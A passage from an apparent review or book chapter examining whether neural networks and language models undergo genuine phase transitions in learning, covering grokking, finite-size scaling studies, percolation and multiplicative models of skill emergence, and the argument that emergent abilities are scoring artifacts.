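A network with continuous weights can still have a sharp threshold. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, studied networks that have to find a hidden direction in their input. In their simplest example, called phase retrieval, each input is a list of d random numbers, and the label is the square of the input's component along the hidden direction. Squaring makes the task hard because an input and its negative get the same label, so an average of the inputs weighted by their labels gives no information about the direction.

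Here d is the size variable, and the control parameter is the number of examples per dimension. The order parameter is the correlation between the direction the network has learned and the true one. For a network with a single neuron, the theory predicts a threshold of about 6.0 examples per dimension. Montanari and Wang trained such neurons with d set to 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, running 60 trials for each condition. They counted a trial as a success if the correlation passed one half. Success rates rose around the predicted threshold.

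The threshold comes from the shape of the loss landscape. Early in training, the neuron moves down steep slopes that are unrelated to the hidden direction. Once it reaches a plateau, where it moves next depends on the curvature. To leave the plateau and learn, it needs a downward-curving path that points partly along the hidden direction, and the landscape has one only when there are more than about six examples per dimension.

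Montanari and Wang proved the threshold for the curvature in the limit of infinite d, after a fixed number of training steps. They did not prove that the same threshold determines whether gradient descent eventually succeeds, though their simulations support it. The figure of 6.0 is also specific to this learner. The best known algorithm needs only half an example per dimension to start finding the direction, and the same neuron needed about a fifth as much data when its starting weights came from a better method.

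The theory also predicts a jump during training. In a run with 5,000 dimensions and 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell first, while the test loss stayed near its starting value. The neuron lined up with the hidden direction only later, and the gap between the two losses closed. This delay gets longer as the amount of data falls toward the threshold, so a threshold in data can help explain a delay in training.

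### The circuit behind a grokking curve

That delayed improvement is a simple form of grokking, which people often call a phase transition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a grokking network had learned. They trained a small transformer to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37 because 150 is 37 more than 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it soon got all of those training sums right. Its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

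The finished network adds by rotating. For a few values of k, it converts each number a into the angle 2πka/113 and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It then combines the angles for the two numbers using

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching formula for sines. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by adding up terms proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1. One value of k would leave too many near misses: with k = 14 alone, an answer that is 8 too high gets 0.998. With all five values weighted equally, the right answer gets 5 and that wrong one gets about 1.4.

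Nanda and colleagues checked this by editing the network's output. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others cut the loss by 70%. They could then measure how much the network relied on those frequencies at earlier checkpoints.

| Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training sums and made no use of the five frequencies |
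| 1,400 to 9,400 | It relied on them more and more for the training sums, but the test loss stayed flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded, and the test loss suddenly dropped |

Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, appears to drive grokking. The rotation circuit solves the problem with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. The networks didn't grok without weight decay or a similar restraint.

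The circuit was therefore largely in place before the test score jumped. As with the children on the balance scale, a sudden change in performance did not mean a sudden change in what had been learned. But the concentration of the network's weights on a few frequencies did rise sharply in the last stage.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measures explain a jump afterwards but don't forecast it, and Nanda and colleagues say they could not predict when the jump would happen.

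The same review describes Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, but a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Below some critical amount of data, memorising should therefore take smaller weights than the general rule. Varma and colleagues predicted from this that a network that had grokked would stop generalising if it was trained further on fewer examples than the critical amount, and that networks trained on close to that amount would generalise only partly. Their experiments confirmed both predictions.

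Neither result settles whether grokking is a phase transition. Every finite system changes smoothly when measured finely enough, so gradual growth in a single network is compatible with a transition. The idea of a critical amount of data does suggest using the amount of data as the control parameter for the test.

### Does the change sharpen with size?

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the test on clock addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. Their size variable is p, the number of hours on the clock. They rejected the number of parameters because changing it changes the learner, whereas increasing p enlarges the task without changing the network. They used only prime values of p because other clocks contain smaller cycles, such as 3, 6, 9 and 12 on an ordinary clock, so those tasks would differ in structure as well as size.

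The control parameter is the share of all possible sums that the network trains on. For each combination of size and share, 50 networks were trained from different seeds and measured at the end of training.

For the order parameter they used the network's internal activity instead of its accuracy. They recorded this activity on sums held back from training and found the independent directions in which it varied. They then calculated

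m = ln(variation in the five strongest directions / variation in all the others).

If the five strongest directions account for 60% of the variation, m is 0.4, and at 90% it is 2.2. A network organised around a few rotations should have a high m.

As p increased, m rose more steeply with the training share, but a crossover can also get somewhat steeper over a limited range. So Bi and colleagues looked for a common crossing point. For each condition they calculated

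U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets mean an average over the 50 seeds. This quantity, which they adapted from one that physicists use for magnets, describes the shape of the spread between seeds and does not depend on the units of m. At a true transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at about the same point, as the rows of the table for phases A and B meet at x = 0. They did, at a training share of about 0.39.

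Bi and colleagues next examined the fluctuations. At a continuous transition, the variation between seeds should peak near the crossing point, and the peak should keep growing with p. In a crossover, it should level off. They fitted the peak heights with a power law, which grows without limit, and with a curve of the form 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. They compared the two using AIC, a score that combines a model's errors with a penalty for its number of adjustable constants. Both curves had two constants, so only their errors affected the comparison. The power law fitted better, both in these runs and in a second set with larger primes and more closely spaced shares.

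| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Clock sizes | 13 primes, 53 to 251 | 6 primes, 149 to 397 |
| Training shares | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Crossing point | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC advantage of the power law | 11.4 | 16.8 |

An AIC advantage of 16.8 is large by the usual standards. Subtraction and multiplication gave similar results in the first set, with advantages of 9.2 and 8.7.

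They could not determine whether the transition was first-order or continuous. At a first-order transition, some seeds should end in one phase and some in the other, which can make U negative. For example, U would be about −2.3 if one network in ten had m = 1 and the rest had m = 0, but 2/3 if all the networks had the same m. The lowest value of U, extrapolated to infinite size, was close to zero in the first set, which suggested a continuous transition, and −0.67 in the second, which suggested a first-order one. But the seeds did not form the two clusters expected at a first-order transition.

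This is the best evidence that grokking involves a phase transition, because the claim could have failed at several points and didn't, but it is still some way from proof. The largest clock is only about seven times the size of the smallest, so over this range, fluctuations that level off at p = 1,000 would look much the same as fluctuations that never level off. Bi and colleagues also tested only one simple form of crossover. The infinite limit is hard to define too, because a network of fixed width would eventually be too small for the task.

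Training time is another possible problem. Each run had at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples. With a training share of 0.4, that allows about 18,000 passes through the training data for p = 53 but only about 325 for p = 397. If networks near the threshold learn slowly, some of the larger cases may have failed for lack of training time rather than data. This might also partly explain why the crossing point was higher in the second set.

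If the transition is real, its control parameter is the amount of data. Bi and colleagues compared networks at the end of training, so their result does not show that the sudden rise in test accuracy during a run is itself a phase transition. Their result also does not involve prerequisite skills, since clock addition is a single task.

Two other studies from 2026 apply finite-size scaling to grokking, but they add little. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) varies the strength of weight decay in models with 0.82, 19 and 85 million parameters. It tests only three strengths at all three sizes, with ten seeds each, and describes this as insufficient for a full finite-size analysis.

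In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) measured how far a disturbance in the training signal spread through networks of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters. The spread grew as roughly the 0.9 power of network size before the networks learned the task and the 1.2 power afterwards. The scaling therefore changed, but this doesn't show that the change gets sharper in larger networks. The main task had only four examples, used for both training and testing, so there was no delayed generalisation to explain. Wang reports that a companion study found the same pattern in ordinary grokking.

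### Barriers, noise and glass

Physicists also disagree about why the wait before grokking is so long. If the transition is first-order, a barrier may separate the memorising state from the general one, and the network stays in the memorising state until a chance event carries it across, as supercooled water stays liquid until the first ice crystal forms. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel developed a first-order theory for two-layer networks. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) describes the barrier in that theory as entropic, meaning that very few settings of the weights lie between the two states.

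Zhang, Shang and colleagues found no such barrier and compared grokking to the slow relaxation of glass. Liquid that cools too quickly can harden in a disordered arrangement, which then drifts extremely slowly towards a more stable one. On this view the network is changing all the time rather than waiting to cross a barrier by chance. Bi and colleagues think their common crossing point is easier to explain with a transition than with slowness alone. But the two ideas are compatible, since a system can have a sharp boundary between its final states and still reach them slowly.

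Ersoy and Wiesner propose a barrier in the loss itself. They trained small linear networks, with three layers of weights and 170 parameters, to learn two features of the data. A penalty on large weights creates traps, where the network has learned one feature or neither and any small change raises the penalised loss. The noise from training on random batches can eventually push the network out of a trap.

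From random starting weights, a network learned both features in about 10 epochs. When Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately started one in the trap with a single feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly. One that started with neither feature took more than 10,000 epochs and escaped in two stages. Escape times followed the law that chemists use for reactions driven by heat, with the learning rate divided by the batch size in the role of temperature:

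ln(escape time) = constant + barrier × batch size / learning rate.

The measurements fitted this line closely (R² = 0.991). When trained on only 25 examples, a trapped network also produced a curve like those seen in grokking.

These experiments show that trapping can cause a long delay followed by a jump, but not that it causes ordinary grokking, because the random start led to no delay. Nanda and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. Their networks grokked consistently even though they trained on the whole training set at every step, so there was no noise from random batches to push them over a barrier. The rotation circuit also grew throughout the plateau, which looks more like gradual progress than being trapped. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that "grokking" may cover several different mechanisms.

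Their use of "phase transition" is also looser than the definition here. As they vary the penalty, the lowest point of the loss landscape jumps from one place to another. Such a jump can happen in a system of any size, as in the cusp model. To show a transition in the strict sense, they would have to enlarge the network and see whether the change in its behaviour became sharper.

### A claim about small language models

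Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a phase transition in a transformer with about 3.6 million parameters that learned to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They trained it with five seeds for up to 600 epochs and sampled text from it during training, counting a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

At first the model produced mostly fragments. Between roughly epochs 200 and 400, the average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of wrong words peaked near epoch 250 and then dropped sharply, while the loss fell smoothly throughout. Several such changes happened close together, which Hong and Hong take as evidence that the model reorganised itself.

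Their main order parameter is the index of dispersion, which is the variance of a set of counts divided by their mean. They computed it from the number of correct words in each 21-word block of text. Randomly scattered rare events give a value of about 1, and more regular events give less. The index for correct words fell from near 1 to well below it, and the index for wrong words did the reverse. They interpret this as correct words becoming orderly and errors becoming random.

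But a simple rise in accuracy would produce the same reversal. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The count in a block of 21 then has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so the index is 1 − q. If q rises from 5% to 90%, the index for correct words falls from 0.95 to 0.10, and the index for wrong words rises from 0.05 to 0.90. Both changes come from having more correct words, without any new order in the text. This explains the overall pattern, though not a brief return towards 1 that Hong and Hong report around epochs 230 to 250. It also weakens the argument from timing, because all these measures come from the same text and would change together as the model learned to spell.

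The claim also fails the test for a more basic reason. Hong and Hong studied only one size of model, so they can't tell whether the change would sharpen in larger models or stay equally smooth. A first step would be to train the same design at several sizes on the same text and compare how quickly each model moves from fragments to words.

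## How accumulating components could produce a jump

The best-established phase transitions in learning occur within single tasks, where the learner accumulates examples rather than component skills. Theorists have proposed two ways in which accumulating component skills could suddenly produce a higher-level one. The simpler is multiplication, where the chance of completing a task is the product of the chances of completing its parts. The other is percolation, where skills become linked until most of them suddenly belong to a single connected group. Both produce steep curves, but only percolation involves a phase transition.

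### Multiplying the parts

Suppose a task needs k independent components, and a learner gets each one right with probability p. It then completes the whole task with probability pᵏ. With ten components:

| Success on each component | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.75 hardly changes the chance of success, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 56 percentage points. The curve is steep near the end but smooth, with no threshold. A larger network may have a higher p, but the same formula applies to it. The rise comes later for tasks with more components. A 50% chance of success requires a p of 0.933 with ten components and 0.993 with a hundred. This point keeps moving towards 1 as components are added, whereas in a phase transition the change would sharpen around a fixed point as the system grew.

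How sudden the rise looks also depends on how quickly the components improve. Suppose the error rate on each of ten components starts at 50% and halves with every tenfold increase in computation. Success on the whole task then goes from 0.1% to 6%, 26%, 52% and 73%. The climb from 6% to 73% takes a thousandfold increase in computation, so multiplying the components' success rates delays the improvement but doesn't make it very abrupt.

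Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, looked for this effect in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each image showed a circle or triangle, either red or blue and either large or small, giving eight combinations. They trained a model on large red circles and on the three combinations that differ from these in one respect. A small blue triangle was at least two changes away from anything in the training data. Classifiers estimated separate probabilities that a generated image had the right shape, colour and size, and the score was the product of these three probabilities.

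The model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the data, but it made most objects red, the most common colour in training, until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, it learned to use blue in combinations one change away from those in the training data. Around the fortieth, it suddenly learned to draw small blue triangles. An additive score, which gave separate credit for each property, rose much more smoothly.

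The jump came mainly from colour, although multiplying the probabilities also obscured the early progress. Once shape and size are right, the product equals the probability of the right colour and rises only as fast as that probability. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of a bottleneck than of accumulation.

Okawa and colleagues found a similar order in photographs of faces that varied in gender, smile and hair colour. The match was only partial, since one unseen combination improved before the training combinations did.

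They also describe an idealised learner that has probability p of acquiring each of n components at every step and never forgets one. After t steps it has all of them with probability

(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

They describe this curve as much sharper for larger n. With p = 5%, the formula gives:

| Components | Steps to reach 10% | Steps to reach 50% | Steps to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14 | 45 |
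| 10 | 31 | 53 | 89 |
| 100 | 74 | 97 | 134 |

Adding components lengthens the wait before the rise, which makes the rise look sharper by comparison, but it doesn't make the rise any quicker. The climb from 10% to 90% takes 43 steps with one component, 58 with ten and 60 with a hundred.

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, a later study of image models by Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), varied how different the two colours and the two sizes looked. The more a property changed the image, the sooner the model learned to control it. When asked for an unseen combination, a partly trained model tended to draw something close to a training combination, then turned suddenly towards the right answer as training continued. At about that turn, the researchers could already get correct images by altering the model's internal representations, although ordinary prompts still failed, so the model had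 the ability before its score improved, as in grokking.

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, reproduced the order with a much simpler task that they could analyse mathematically. Their model learns a property sooner if its signal is stronger or its examples are more varied, so the order can arise even when no property is a prerequisite for another. Their analysis also predicted that accuracy on an unseen combination could rise, fall and rise again, and they then observed this in a diffusion model. The fall is hard to explain if a learner never loses a component.

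### Are the components independent?

The formula pᵏ assumes that failing at one component doesn't make failing at the others more likely. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this assumption in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*. They trained image models to control two to four properties at once, then asked for a value of one property outside the range used in training. The other properties mostly stayed accurate, except that asking for an object too far from the centre could also spoil its size, rotation or shape.

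A model may also fail to separate the components. When the training images in one of Okawa and colleagues' experiments did not vary the properties one at a time, the model drew small triangles instead of small circles, and further training on the missing combinations did not fix this. The model's design also affects this separation. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) found that adding a continuous training objective to models that represent images as discrete tokens helped them keep properties separate internally.

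For language models, the natural test is a long task made of similar steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

ln s / ln p.

For an even chance of success, the formula gives about 7 steps when p is 0.9, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used it to argue that tiny gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. To check its assumptions, they gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and at each turn named a word whose number the model had to add to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

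Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, was almost always right on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes after 15 turns. If p were constant, an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would be low enough to produce this result. But accuracy fell as the task went on, even when the researchers replaced all the earlier answers with correct ones. It fell further when they inserted mistakes into the history, and larger models were no less prone to this. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering.

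These two effects have different consequences for pᵏ. The decline with length lowers the chance of a perfect run, but the effect of earlier mistakes doesn't, because a run that contains a mistake has already failed. Earlier mistakes do cause mistakes to cluster in the same runs, so multiplying the turns' average accuracies together would underestimate how many runs are perfect.

Larger models managed many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on the first. But *LEAD* (2026) points out that greater accuracy on each step does not by itself stop errors from compounding over long tasks.

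### When scattered links join up

Percolation starts from a random graph, a set of points with links between randomly chosen pairs. Let c be the average number of links per point. When c is below 1, the points form only small clusters. When c is above 1, one cluster, called the giant component, contains a substantial share of all the points, however many there are.

The threshold is at 1 because, when someone follows the links outwards from a point, each point they reach leads to about c new ones. The trail soon dies out if c is less than 1, but may keep growing if it is greater than 1.

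The size of the giant component follows from a similar argument. Let S be the share of points that belong to it. A point is outside it only if none of its links lead there, which has probability e^(−cS) in a large random graph. Therefore

S = 1 − e^(−cS).

If a task needs four skills and all four must be in the giant component, the chance of success is about S⁴.

| Average links per skill, c | Share in the giant component, S | Chance that four skills are all in it |
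|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3.0 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

This is a phase transition in the strict sense, because the corner at c = 1 becomes perfectly sharp as the number of points grows without limit. The transition is continuous, like the loss of magnetism in iron, so S never jumps. The last column combines percolation with multiplication, which hides the threshold. A researcher who saw only the scores on four-skill tasks would notice little until c was well above 1.

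### From texts to skills

To apply percolation to language models, theorists have to define the points and links. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) begins with a learner that can acquire a skill from a text only if it already has every other skill the text requires. Suppose one text requires adding, another requires adding and multiplying, and a third requires multiplying and expanding brackets. The learner acquires adding from the first text, which lets it learn multiplying from the second and then expanding brackets from the third, but it would learn none of these skills without the first text.

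This produces a cascade with a sharp threshold. If texts require three skills on average and the learner sees as many texts as there are skills, Liao and colleagues' equations imply that it ends up with about a third of the skills and fails to understand 86% of new texts. With 5% more texts, it acquires 91% of the skills and fails to understand only 24%. As the number of skills approaches infinity, the jump becomes a true discontinuity.

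The cascade comes closest of these models to the original hypothesis, because the accumulated skills cause the jump. But the skills have no fixed order, since any skill can help the learner acquire any other that appears in the same text.

In another version, Liao and colleagues add a hierarchy in which each specialised skill requires several basic ones. The learner then faces two thresholds. In their example, it needs about one basic text per basic skill and one specialised text per specialised skill. With too few basic texts, extra specialised texts help very little.

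Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, combine the cascade with a hierarchy that has more levels. Their learner acquires concepts from texts by the same process, then builds skills from the concepts. The skills are arranged in levels, and the learner acquires a skill only when it has all the skill's prerequisites on the level below and at least one concept connected to the skill.

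Two skills on the same level are linked if they appear together often enough in the training texts and the learner has the prerequisites of both. The learner can combine any skills connected by a chain of links. If a level has N skills and each pair is linked with probability q, then c is about qN, and the giant component appears when q passes 1/N. With 1,000 skills, that is one linked pair in every thousand. More training computation allows for more text and a larger model, which can hold more concepts, so q rises until the level passes its threshold.

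Because of prerequisites, a moderate improvement in the lower skills can take the level above from having no giant component to having one that contains most of its skills. If each skill has two prerequisites, a pair has four, and the chance that all four are in the giant component of the lower level is S⁴. Suppose there is enough text to give each higher skill five links on average if all prerequisites were met. When S on the lower level is 0.58, the average is 5 × 0.12, or 0.6, and the higher level has no giant component. When S reaches 0.80, the average is 5 × 0.40, or 2, and the giant component contains about 80% of the higher skills.

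The same model can explain plateaus. Most tasks include questions that require skills from different levels, so overall accuracy is a weighted average of many curves, each rising at its own threshold. This average rises smoothly if the levels are spread around a single value, but levels off between rises if they form separate groups. In one example with 100 levels, Nayak and Varshney place 40% of the questions around level 20, another 40% around level 60 and the rest around level 95. Accuracy should therefore level off near 40% and again near 80%.

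They conclude that a plateau may signal further jumps. But the curve looks the same if the model has reached its limit, and nobody knows in advance which levels a real benchmark requires. Because the levels aren't fixed beforehand, the theory can fit a sudden rise, a smooth one or a series of steps, so fitting any particular curve is weak evidence for it.

Nayak and Varshney compare their predictions about model size and data with published scaling results, but they do not test the skill graph on a trained network. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) extends the graph to models that reason step by step and compares the resulting trends with published scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 on a mathematics competition. Neither set of results shows which skills a model can combine.

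### A test in an artificial language

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, compared a percolation model with trained transformers. They invented a language with 900 entities, such as "man" or "telephone", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall" or "walk". They divided both equally among ten classes and gave each entity a random 15% of the properties in its own class, so a telephone could ring but not walk. The transformers were trained on new sentences at every step.

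The models started to write grammatical sentences after about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps they suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Soon afterwards they improved sharply at two narrower tasks, unscrambling sentences and writing sentences with given words. At around 10,000 steps they began to learn which descriptions suit which entities. Memorisation alone could have given them a score of at most about 20% on this, but they later reached 30 to 35%, so they must have inferred some pairs they had never seen.

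Percolation could explain the jump. If "man" and "lawyer" share some properties, they probably belong to the same class, so a property seen only with "man" may also suit "lawyer". Longer chains of shared properties can connect entities that have none in common. With E entities and K properties, a giant component, meaning a connected group that includes a large share of them, appears once the model has seen about √(EK) different entity-property pairs. With the number of entities fixed, quadrupling the number of properties should double the number of training steps before the ability appears.

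That prediction held for descriptions. When Lubana and colleagues changed the number of properties, the point where the models began to improve moved roughly in proportion to the square root of that number. For unscrambling descriptive sentences, however, that point grew as the 1.5 power of the number of properties, so four times as many properties meant eight times as many steps before improvement began. With twice as many entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues could not explain this, and suspect that unscrambling depends on other mechanisms that the model also has to learn.

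The square-root result is the best experimental support for percolation in a trained language model, but it has other possible explanations. Lubana and colleagues mention that the threshold for detecting separate communities in a network scales the same way. They also tested only how the starting point moves, not where it lies. For this language, the formula puts the threshold at about 4,000 distinct pairs, and the models had probably seen many more than that after 10,000 batches of sentences.

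Lining up the curves also does not show that the change becomes sharper in larger systems, which is the usual test for a phase transition. Minniti and colleagues point out that a sudden change on one task cannot show whether a network has acquired one reusable computation or several partial ones.

Sethi and colleagues' image models provide some indirect support for percolation. They learned combinations of features such as colour and shape better from a few examples of many combinations than from many examples of a few. Percolation predicts this, because another example of the same combination adds no new link. However, variety would also help a learner that does best on combinations close to those it has seen.

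Zhao describes a related result for a simplified form of attention. The model memorises its training tasks if there are too few of them, but learns to handle new tasks if the training tasks are varied enough. Mathematicians can analyse this change in the limit of infinite size, but it depends on the variety of tasks and involves no hierarchy of skills.

### Combinations that improve gradually

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) starts from a similar graph but has no phase transition. Arora and Goyal assume that understanding each piece of text requires several skills drawn at random. They test understanding with multiple-choice questions, such as whom a pronoun refers to. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on texts that require that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills is its success rate on texts that require both.

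Arora and Goyal take the scaling laws as given instead of modeling training. They look at excess loss, which is the loss that remains after subtracting the natural unpredictability of language. Excess loss roughly halves when model size and training data both increase tenfold. They assume that mistakes on questions that test skills fall at about the same rate. Because skills occur in random combinations, the remaining mistakes cannot all be concentrated on a large share of the skills, so most skills must improve.

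They extend this guarantee to combinations of skills by joining texts together. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, and one ten times larger makes mistakes on 5%. If the larger model's texts are joined in pairs, at most 10% of the joined texts contain a mistake. Each joined text requires twice as many skills, which can be grouped into pairs. The larger model therefore has the same guarantee for pairs of skills as the smaller one has for single skills. Another tenfold increase in scale extends the guarantee to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight.

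Most of these combinations cannot have been in the training data. In Arora and Goyal's example, a model with 10,000 skills trains on 10 trillion tokens and becomes competent at most groups of eight skills. There are 10³² possible groups, counting different orders separately.

Arora and Goyal call this "slow emergence", in which no skill is a prerequisite for another and combinations don't suddenly become possible at any scale. Halving the excess loss doubles the size of the groups, much as halving the error rate in multiplication roughly doubles the number of steps a learner can complete with a given probability when p is near 1.

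Arora and Goyal reach a different conclusion from Nayak and Varshney largely because they define success differently. Arora and Goyal count mistakes, which decline smoothly as loss falls. Nayak and Varshney ask whether a chain of links connects the skills, which becomes true suddenly once the number of links passes a threshold.

An experiment could help decide between the percolation model and Arora and Goyal's argument. In the percolation model, groups of skills of every size begin to improve at the same threshold. Pairs reach 50% success at about 1.7 links per skill, groups of four at 2.2 and groups of eight at 2.7. If links grew in proportion to computation, going from pairs to groups of eight would take only about 56% more computation. Under Arora and Goyal's argument, the same step could take up to a hundredfold increase in scale. Their argument guarantees only a minimum rate of progress,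 so faster progress would not refute it, but progress that slow would count against percolation.

### Which assumptions have support?

All these models simplify, and researchers have checked only some of the simplifications in trained networks.

| Assumption | Where it matters | Evidence from trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Components fail independently | Multiplication | Mostly holds for simple image models; fails for long sums in language models |
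| Learners never lose a component | Okawa and colleagues' idealised learner | Yang and colleagues saw accuracy on unseen combinations fall and recover |
| Combining is transitive: if A combines with B, and B with C, then A combines with C | Nayak and Varshney | Indirect support from Lubana and colleagues' artificial language |
| A skill requires all its prerequisites | Nayak and Varshney; the hierarchy in Liao and colleagues | Language models passed a composite task before at least one supposed part in 22 of 76 cases |
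| Links between skills are random | All the graph models | True by design in the artificial language; untested for ordinary text |
| Mistakes on questions track excess loss | Arora and Goyal | Assumed |

The percolation models depend most on the assumption of transitivity, because without it a giant component would not let a learner combine skills it had never seen together. The assumption is plausible for the artificial language, where sharing properties is good evidence of belonging to the same class, but less plausible for skills in general. A model may be able to translate a recipe and to convert its quantities from ounces to grams, but not to do both at once. Phi-2 had this kind of trouble with follow-up questions about fractions.

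Skills in ordinary text are also probably not linked at random. Pages that require integration usually require algebra too, but rarely require recognizing irony. If skills form tight groups with few links between them, each group could pass its threshold separately, and a model might learn to combine mathematical skills with each other long before it could combine them with skills from other subjects.

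Liao and colleagues also assume, in calculating the giant component, that the learner acquires each skill independently of the others, and their simulations don't match the theory when texts require only one or two skills on average. Arora and Goyal allow for separate groups of texts, such as science and coding, but their theory cannot predict how quickly the loss will fall in each.

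## Whether the jumps with scale depend on the scoring

Most of these theories try to explain jumps that researchers had reported in large language models. Some of those jumps may come from how researchers scored the answers. If so, premise 3, that a higher skill appears abruptly, loses some of its best-known evidence.

### The original examples

Wei and colleagues gathered many of the examples in 2022. They compared finished models of different sizes, mostly within five families, and noted the smallest model that did clearly better than chance at each task.

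| Task | Smallest model to do clearly better than chance | Next smaller model in the family |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 6.7 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 13 billion |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 7.1 billion |
| TruthfulQA, a test of answering questions truthfully | Gopher, 280 billion | 7.1 billion |
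| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM, 540 billion | 62 billion |

The two models are close in size only in the first row. The Gopher models compared on TruthfulQA differ fortyfold in size, and the family has no model in between, so the score could have risen gradually anywhere in that range.

More examples came from BIG-bench, which Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* describes as a collection of 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers. Two members of Wei's team sorted a slightly larger version by hand. They labelled 25 tasks as emergent in GPT-3 or LaMDA, including unscrambling words, spotting irony and matching Swahili proverbs with English ones. They labelled other tasks as emergent only in PaLM.

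If the jumps came from multiplying many steps together, arithmetic should have produced more than its share. It produced relatively few, while analogies, truthfulness and social reasoning were among the categories with the most. Most categories had fewer than twenty tasks, though, so this ranking is not very reliable.

### Breakthroughness and linearity

Srivastava and colleagues, who introduced BIG-bench in 2022, had already proposed a way to measure jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate their two formulas. Put the models in order of size, and call the change in score from one model to the next a step. Then

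breakthroughness = range / √(median of the squared steps)

linearity = range / √(mean of the squared steps).

The range is the best score minus the worst, and it is negative if the worst score came from the larger of the two models. One very large step hardly affects the median but greatly increases the mean, so a jump makes breakthroughness high and linearity low. If scores rise by the same amount at every step, both measures equal the number of steps.

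The scores that Brown and colleagues published for the eight GPT-3 models, which give seven steps, show how this works:

| Task | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even progress | 7 | 7 |
| Restoring words with cycled letters | 7 | 6.1 |
| Two-digit addition | 33 | 4.1 |
| Three-digit addition | about 320 | 2.9 |

The formulas use model sizes only to rank the models, so the thirteenfold gap between the two largest GPT-3 models counts as one step, just as a doubling would.

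### The argument that scoring creates the jumps

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered an alternative explanation. Their argument runs as follows:

1. As the models in a family get larger, their loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly, for example as a power law.
2. The probability of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly.
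3. Researchers then apply a score that distorts this smooth change. Exact match gives credit only if every token is right, so the probabilities multiply. Multiple-choice grading gives credit only if the right option is the most probable one.
4. Small tests hide low accuracy. A model that gets one question in a thousand right will score zero on a hundred questions about nine times in ten.
5. Most families have few large models, so a gradual rise between two sizes looks like a step.

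A curve could then look sharp and unpredictable even if the models' token-by-token predictions improved smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues say this explains some reported jumps, but that language models may still have genuine ones.

The first step is the most doubtful, because scaling laws describe average loss over many kinds of text, and the loss on answers to one kind of question may not follow the same smooth curve.

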